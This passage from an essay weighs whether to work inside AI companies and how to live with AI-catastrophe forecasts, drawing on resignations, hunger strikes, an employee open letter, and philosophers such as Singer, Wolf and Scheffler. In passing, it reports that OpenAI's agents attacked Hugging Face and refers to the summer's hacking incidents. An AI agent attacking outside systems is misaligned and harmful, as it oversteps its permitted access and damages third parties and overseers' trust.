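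He also describes what he achieved by speaking up inside OpenAI. The company was drafting a policy that rated the dangers of its systems, with "Critical" as the highest level. The draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew was Critical, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems rated High or Critical unless the company could first lower the risk. OpenAI adopted the commitment, but the chief executive still made the main decision and could overrule the safety advisers.

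Saunders came to distrust OpenAI's leaders and resigned. He had planned to leave quietly, until he received an exit agreement under which departing staff could lose their equity, worth millions of dollars for some, if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public. Saunders now thinks the safest default for someone who can't uphold their principles is to leave.

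### The case for working inside, and the case against

Suppose an AI company offers Ines, who knows a great deal about drugs, a job testing whether its models help people to make poisons.

The best argument for accepting is that the company will release the models whether or not she works there, and that the next applicant knows less than she does. She might catch an answer that would have killed somebody. She would also see systems that outsiders can't, and she could object before a decision was final, as Saunders did. Hubinger stays at Anthropic although he has said publicly that it has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and isn't clearly on track to find one. If everyone who shared his fears left, the people who saw the least danger would judge whether the next system was safe.

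The best case against joining begins with the point that her tests would make the models easier to sell, and the sales would pay for more powerful ones. Regulators might also be less careful if they heard that a pharmacist had checked everything. Saunders warns that staff have both obvious and subtle conflicts of interest, and that if all the talent goes to the companies, nobody outside will be able to judge what they are doing. At a government institute, Ines could test every company's models and own no shares in any of them. Influence inside a company is also hard to measure, so she could keep telling herself for years that she would soon have more.

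The kind of job matters more than the employer. Someone who thinks that more capable models are likely to end in disaster has little reason to help make them more capable, since her replacement would probably do it slightly worse. She has more reason to test models, provided that a bad result can stop a release and that she remains free to speak about it.

Ines could also apply Saunders's third rule to herself. Before her first day, she could write down what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that had failed her tests, and give the list to a friend. After two years, with shares about to vest and colleagues she likes, she would find it much easier to think of a reason to stay.

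### Hunger strikes outside the companies

Some people have tried to change AI companies by protesting outside their offices. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and use its resources to halt the AI race through international negotiation. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives.

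Trazzi asked for less. According to *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to state publicly that it would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. A sceptic thought such an agreement extremely unlikely without an order from the American government, and suggested asking DeepMind to call for such an order. Another reader thought the condition made the demand clever, because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and campaigners would get a lot of publicity.

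Reichstadter defended his strike in two ways. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he says he couldn't live with himself if he let society sleepwalk into disaster, which is close to Williams's idea of integrity. He also argues that protest can be effective, citing the 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama. He says 5,000 schoolchildren went to jail in that campaign and that it led directly to the Civil Rights Act. The comparison is weak because the Birmingham police turned dogs and fire hoses on children in front of cameras, while Anthropic's staff could walk past a man in a chair.

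When his statement appeared online as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter defended the choice of Anthropic, the more cautious company, only by its likely effects. The commenter argued that many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker outside would start more arguments within the company. A reader of the same statement on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a hunger strike works by forcing someone to act or by winning attention. In that reader's view, this one clearly couldn't force anyone to act, and probably only people who already agreed would notice it.

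The reader's first prediction was right. Two weeks in, Anthropic had not responded publicly, and neither company stopped its work. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. The prediction about attention was too pessimistic. Trazzi (2026), in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, reports coverage by The Verge, the Telegraph and Sky News, as well as support from employees inside DeepMind. He had told a doubter that the strike would do more good than harm, and he offers his documentary about the strike as the best answer. He is not a neutral judge, and press coverage falls far short of a halt. But the strikers endangered only their own health, and if someone would have gone on strike even without an audience, the lack of a result doesn't show that he was wrong to do it.

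### "Pacing the Frontier"

On a video call with Sheremet, Reichstadter recalled the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there. He hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic. Ten months later, hundreds of its employees signed a public statement about the race, though they asked for much less than he had.

The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such work down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,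 and Meta*, stresses that they do not ask any company to slow down now.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early tally based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, includes 267 anonymous names among 1,134, so some signatories apparently thought signing openly might harm them.

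They defended the letter by its possible effects. Each company believes that if it slows down alone, less cautious rivals will overtake it. Lena's neighbours are in a similar position if each would shovel but expects the others to stay in bed. Knowing who else is willing helps them. Employees of Google and OpenAI had used this reasoning in an earlier letter about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

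People who signed the same text held very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences. Nate Soares thought the wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, officials would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commutes it could provide. Mowshowitz replied that vaguer wording had won more signatures, including some from people who could act on it.

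OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had published figures on how its early-stage training had improved over time and had proposed that the whole industry use such figures to measure its pace. A shared measure would make a slowdown easier to verify, but would not by itself cause one.

The letter's signatories went back to work the next morning, so signing it was not a refusal to take part. Going back is consistent for those who think the work is acceptable as long as somebody develops safeguards in time, but it is harder to defend for anyone who thinks the work is already wrong. A navigator who signed a petition for stricter rules on bombing and flew again that night would still be taking part in the raids.

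### Leaving in public

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter full of poetry. He had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Of the reasons people have given for leaving, his is the closest to Williams's.

The most widely read resignation came on 8 September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to win the race themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

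International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes how the researcher's reasons for resigning changed. At first he only wanted to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore." Later he decided that resigning could also have a useful effect. He wanted companies to coordinate, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. "It's happening anyway" is the first premise of the replacement argument, and his question suggests an answer to it, which is that people who could each be replaced individually can still bargain together.

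Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He left after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of drumming up interest in the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's post on the social network X had more than 115 million views within about a day, Axios reported, though that count includes repeat views by the same person. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and attributes the difference in response to reach and political timing. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. Between the post and the testimony, Amodei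 called for a slower pace, with support from Sam Altman, but the summer's hacking incidents explain that at least as well as Coxon's resignation does. Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon's labour quickly. Any influence he had came from speaking out, and people listened because he had worked there. A chemist who turned down the job at the start, as George wanted to, would have had no such audience. Still, it would be a mistake to join a company just to resign publicly, because the work done before leaving has real effects and people would soon stop being impressed by such resignations.

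Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest stock market launch ever, and the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close. Coxon spoke to protesters outside its headquarters that day. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he now thinks only political action will slow AI companies.

Ten days earlier, at Stanford University, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. People on social media mocked him, and within days he promised to give everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations. If the shares are a reward for taking part in a wrong, he has good reason not to keep the proceeds. Giving the money away does more good than handing back the shares, which would only enrich OpenAI's other owners. But until he sells, the organisations he means to support will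 gain whenever OpenAI becomes more valuable.

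## How much of an ordinary life to give up

Coxon quit his job over AI and Reichstadter went on hunger strike, while Ines has offered four hours a week. She sings in a choir on Thursdays and wonders whether someone who really thought catastrophe was 60% likely would still go.

The philosopher Peter Singer's best-known argument suggests that she shouldn't. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. His argument runs roughly as follows:

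1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter much less.
4. So they ought to give them up.

If a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning, he should wade in, even though he will ruin his clothes. Peter Singer thinks the duty is the same if the child is far away or if other people could also help. Taken strictly, his argument would require people to keep giving until giving more would hurt them about as much as it helped anyone else. The study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* stresses how much this differs from the usual view that such help is generous but optional.

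Singer's principle covers what a person has the power to prevent, and Ines can't prevent an AI catastrophe. But it would be odd to ignore a chance of preventing one, so suppose the principle counts expected lives too. If 200 hours of campaigning lowered the risk by one in a billion, she would save one life in expectation for every 25 hours. Choir takes about 100 hours a year, so she would have to give it up, and then much of what she does with her children.

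If the true effect is a thousand times smaller, she saves one life for every 25,000 hours. She would then do far more good by working extra shifts and donating the money to a malaria-net charity, which can save a child for several thousand dollars. So even if the catastrophe turns out to be unpreventable, Singer's principle still requires her to give up her evenings, but for some other cause.

### Saints, heroes and oboe players

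Many people think Singer asks for more than duty requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modern debate about acts that go beyond duty began with a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson. His examples include a saintly doctor who volunteers to treat the sick in a city with plague and a heroic soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. The doctor may feel bound to go, but his colleagues who stay at home haven't failed in their duty, and he would have no right to tell them they had.

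Elizabeth Pybus, in a reply also called *Saints and Heroes*, denies that any act goes beyond duty. That is hard to accept in the soldier's case. If jumping on the grenade was his duty, it was presumably also the duty of the five men beside him, and all five failed to do their duty even though only one man was needed to cover the grenade.

In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf doubts that people should want to be moral saints, whom she defines as people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Her Loving Saint finds happiness in making others happy, while her Rational Saint wants the same pleasures as everyone else but gives them up out of duty. Neither has time for the oboe, Victorian novels or tennis. Neither can easily enjoy sarcasm, which involves some resignation to people's faults, or fine cooking, because nobody could show that making a duck pâté was the best use of the labour.

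Wolf distinguishes the moral saint from an Olympic swimmer, who also gives up a lot. She argues that the swimmer wants swimming more than she wants other things, whereas the saint's wish to be good overrules or replaces his other wishes. Wolf wonders how much the Loving Saint ever loved fishing if he can drop his fishing trip so easily. She suspects the Rational Saint of self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

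Adams (1984), in *Saints*, answers that the people we first think of as saints were rarely dull, that they fascinated almost everyone who met them, and that they had joys only saints can know. This is a good reply about St Francis, but it is less helpful to an ordinary person who gives up the oboe without becoming a saint.

Wolf allows that a person can be passionate about a concrete moral goal in a way that she can't be about morality in general. A researcher absorbed in making AI safe may therefore be more like the swimmer than the saint. Ines would be closer to the Rational Saint if she left the choir only because she couldn't justify staying.

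Wolf's argument shows that a good life contains things nobody can defend hour by hour against the most useful alternative, but not that an oboist may finish her piece while a child drowns outside. Ines can respect both points by helping in any emergency in front of her and otherwise setting aside a fixed share of her time and money. The exact share will be somewhat arbitrary, but once she has chosen it, she doesn't have to decide again each Thursday whether choir is justified, and she is less likely to burn out than someone who accepts unlimited responsibility.

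### Whether worse odds ask for more

The share of her life that Ines should give up grows with the danger only up to a point, because it depends partly on how much her effort achieves. The same increase in the log odds of survival raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. So Ines has a stronger reason to give her time if humanity's chances fall from 99% to 50%, but that reason weakens again if they fall further to 1%, unless she thinks she may have misjudged the odds.

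Worse odds are also a better reason for Ines to donate her savings than to miss her children's bedtime. If she probably won't reach her eighties, she loses less by giving away the money she has put aside for them, but she loses more by giving up an evening with her children, because there may be fewer evenings left. If she expected the world to last ten more years instead of forty, each evening would be four times as large a part of the time she had left.

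### What depends on people coming after us

All this assumes that choir would still be worth going to. Samuel Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* (2012) that much of what people care about would lose its appeal if they knew humanity was about to end. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He imagines that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to this, even though it wouldn't shorten their own life.

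Part of the horror is that everyone you love would die too. To remove that factor, Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live to a normal age, so nobody's friends or children have to die early. People still sink into apathy. The government has to open pornography shops to keep up their interest in sex, and the narrator hardly enjoys books, music or wine any more.

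Scheffler suggests that people in this position would stop seeing reasons to do many things and stop caring about them, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. Cancer research is one example, since a cure may take generations to find and would benefit many generations after that. Political reform is similar. Writers and scholars would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a religion or a language would have nobody to pass it on to. He thinks even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might lose some of its value, because we may understand a human life as part of a succession of generations.

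Scheffler wants to explain why people happily work towards goals that nobody will reach until after they are dead. This is his reply to the objection that people always drop goals they can't reach. A cancer researcher isn't put off by knowing that she will die before a cure arrives, but she would be if she knew that everyone else would die before then too. World leaders also don't hold crisis meetings about the fact that everybody now alive will die. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

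Another objection is that the characters in the novel are reacting to a shock. They grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas everyone learns as a child that they will die. Scheffler doubts that shock explains the characters' reaction. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. No one can test this, since no such people exist.

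Harry Frankfurt and Wolf, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, both thought he went too far. Frankfurt argued that whatever we value for its own sake would keep its value, which includes much more than comfort and pleasure. A string quartet can play Haydn for the pleasure of playing it well, even if nobody will ever play it again. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that both of Scheffler's scenarios might leave value and meaning largely intact.

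These replies are more persuasive about value than about motivation. The quartet may be right that Haydn is still worth playing but be too miserable to play. *Death and the Afterlife*, an essay by the philosopher Mark Johnston in Boston Review, calls this kind of reaction demoralisation. A demoralised person may need company or rest more than an argument. Even if life would still be worth living, it would be reasonable to mourn what it had lost.

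Activities are most likely to keep their value if they are good while they last or help somebody soon. Nursing, friendship, singing and teaching a child to swim are fairly safe, but founding a university or planting an oak forest isn't. Many activities are mixed. A historian, for example, might still enjoy working in the archive but care less about finishing the book.

Scheffler's cases also differ from Ines's because his characters know that a catastrophe is coming. Ines thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be around to use a cancer cure, and at those odds a researcher still has much of her reason to look for one.

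Not everyone who expects an AI catastrophe becomes apathetic. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, an online discussion from about 2022, one person said they had asked out their crushes, with good results, and another had got back together with a partner of ten years. One gave up the idea of writing a novel because AI would soon write better ones, while another started writing short stories for the same reason.

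### Value now and value later

Bloom distinguishes "harvesting", or enjoying value now, from "sowing", or preparing to have it later. He gives several reasons to harvest as well as sow, even though the future could be so large that a person might think she should only sow. People need rest, fun and company to work well, and the future might never come. Someone who never enjoys anything may also lose sight of what she is trying to protect.

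He thinks doom should in theory shift the balance towards the present, but that in practice the balance depends mostly on what each person needs to flourish. He recalls reading about a man who longed to travel but couldn't afford it. The man wanted to travel mostly for the food, so he ate at foreign restaurants in his own city.

Bloom also suggests working more and playing less when there is a clear way to improve the odds, and sacrificing less when there isn't. He credits a colleague with the idea of a trade between the different people one might turn out to be. Before Ines knows whether her work will matter, she would want the version of herself whose work matters to do most of the work, and the other version to have more evenings off.

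She can apply this within a single year. Four hours a week comes to about 200 hours a year. If parliament will vote on an inspection law in March, she could instead work ten hours a week for the eight weeks before the vote and about three for the rest of the year. The total is nearly the same, but she does more of the work while members are deciding how to vote. When she is tired, it may be convenient to believe that more work would have no effect, so she should set a date to reconsider.

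### Choices that go wrong if the world goes on

In 2023 Mowshowitz published advice for people who were frightened about AI. He thought disaster very likely, though less likely than Yudkowsky did, but he still told readers that normal life was worth living. His main reason was that people have few good ways to gain much if the world ends, even if they accept being much worse off if it continues. A person can enjoy some pleasures sooner, but each extra one adds less, and even the most alarming forecasts left enough time for her debts to come due.

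So he advised most people to keep saving. In an emergency, an American can still empty a retirement account early by paying tax and a 10% penalty. He advised against large debts other than a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 gains little if she prepares to repay it, and will be in serious trouble if she doesn't and 2033 arrives as usual. He approved of doing the most important things on a wish list early, but thought that living only for fun would feel empty within a year or so.

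He also repeated a story that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, didn't pay into their pensions because they expected to die before retiring. A reader looked for a source and couldn't find one. If the story is true, those who lived to retire in the 1980s would have had less money.

Mowshowitz later wrote that he no longer endorsed every detail of the advice and that it needed an update for 2025, but that its core still seemed true. One reader agreed that it needed updating. The original had treated it as plausible that AI would stall or face so many legal barriers that life stayed fairly normal, which the reader now thought much less likely. Another reader, aged 34, had decided to save less, not to put off anything he really wanted to do, and probably not to have biological children.

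The advice depends on the forecast, and Mowshowitz says that enough confidence in an early disaster would change it. It also does more to prepare people for a future without a disaster than to protect things that can't wait. If Ines puts off visiting her elderly father to work overtime for her pension, she may lose the chance to see him whether or not a disaster comes.

### Turning twenty

The advice is harder to follow for someone who has barely started a normal life. In December 2025 Parv Mahajan, a student about to turn twenty, published an essay about feeling that everything was both hopeless and extremely urgent. Mahajan had stopped going to lectures because they no longer seemed worth the time, and worked until too tired to put a sentence together. Mahajan also spent hours with friends, hugged people tighter, felt lonely and wasted days. For months Mahajan had cried at the sight of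 a leaf or a lit building, because the world it was part of might end.

A fifteen-year-old replied that people in their twenties and thirties had at least had a normal school life. A 24-year-old had been burned out for nearly a year after reading Yudkowsky at 21, but was now much calmer and doing safety research. Older readers remembered expecting nuclear war. A 51-year-old professor thought it extremely likely that Mahajan would live through the coming decades, and advised going to some of the lectures, since people who skip the foundations can mistake a superficial understanding for a real one.

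These accounts show how the belief can affect a young person's daily life. They aren't evidence that the belief is true, and people who weren't troubled by the same forecasts had less reason to reply.

### A degree under two forecasts

Suppose Ines's elder daughter, Clara, is 18 and wants to be a doctor. She would train for six years and then work for forty. She could instead train as a nurse in three years and retire at the same age. Or she could borrow enough to travel for six years and start repaying at 24.

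The table compares a 10% and a 60% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. To keep the arithmetic simple, the risk is spread evenly over the next twenty years and is zero after that, and Clara dies of nothing else before she retires.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she qualifies as a doctor | 97% | 82% |
| Average years of work as a doctor | 36 | 19 |
| Chance that she qualifies as a nurse | 98.5% | 91% |
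| Average years of work as a nurse | 39 | 22 |
| Chance that she is alive when the travel debt falls due | 97% | 82% |

Even at 60%, Clara would probably qualify as a doctor and could expect about nineteen years of work after six years of study. The higher risk halves the value of both careers but hardly changes how they compare. Based on the working years alone, medicine is the better choice at 10% if she values a year as a doctor at least 8% more than a year as a nurse, and at 60% if she values it about 14% more. If she strongly prefers medicine, it is a good choice under both forecasts. She would very probably have to repay any money she borrowed to travel, so borrowing is a bad choice at either level of risk.

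When a catastrophe is likely to happen matters more than its total probability. If Clara were 95% sure of one within five years, she would have a 5% chance of qualifying and could expect only two years of work. She would do better to spend her time on something she already valued. The figures also leave out the possibility that humanity survives and AI takes over much of what doctors do. An Indian doctor in the 2022 discussion had considered this and avoided any specialist training that would take more than ten years.

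Clara can improve any of these plans by choosing a course she would enjoy for its own sake, keeping her debts small, and taking a shorter trip this summer. She will then have had four good years if the world ends in her fourth, and will have lost almost nothing if it doesn't.

### Having a child

A similar calculation is less useful to someone deciding whether to have a child. With the same even spread of risk, a child born today would have a 9% chance of dying in the catastrophe before eighteen under the milder forecast and a 54% chance under the worse one. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, so the worse forecast is less unusual than it sounds, though parents then had much less choice about having children.

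Mowshowitz advises people to have children anyway, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. The Indian doctor agrees and intends to have children, even though he thinks they probably won't outlive childhood. He says he would rather have lived and died in an accident at five than never have lived. Others in these discussions have decided against having children. One would love to have healthy children but can't bear the thought of their dying early. Another fears that AI might cause extreme suffering instead of death.

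Two people can agree about the odds and still disagree about whether to have a child, without either miscalculating. For someone who thinks a short, happy life is good for the child who has it, even the 60% forecast isn't a decisive reason against having one. Someone who thinks no number of happy years makes up for bringing a child into a likely early death may hesitate even at 10%.

The decision to have a child can't be reversed once the child is born, whereas savings can be spent later and a student can change course. Waiting is a sensible precaution for a couple in their twenties who expect to know more in three years. But a woman of 41 who waits three years may no longer be able to conceive, whatever the forecast is by then.
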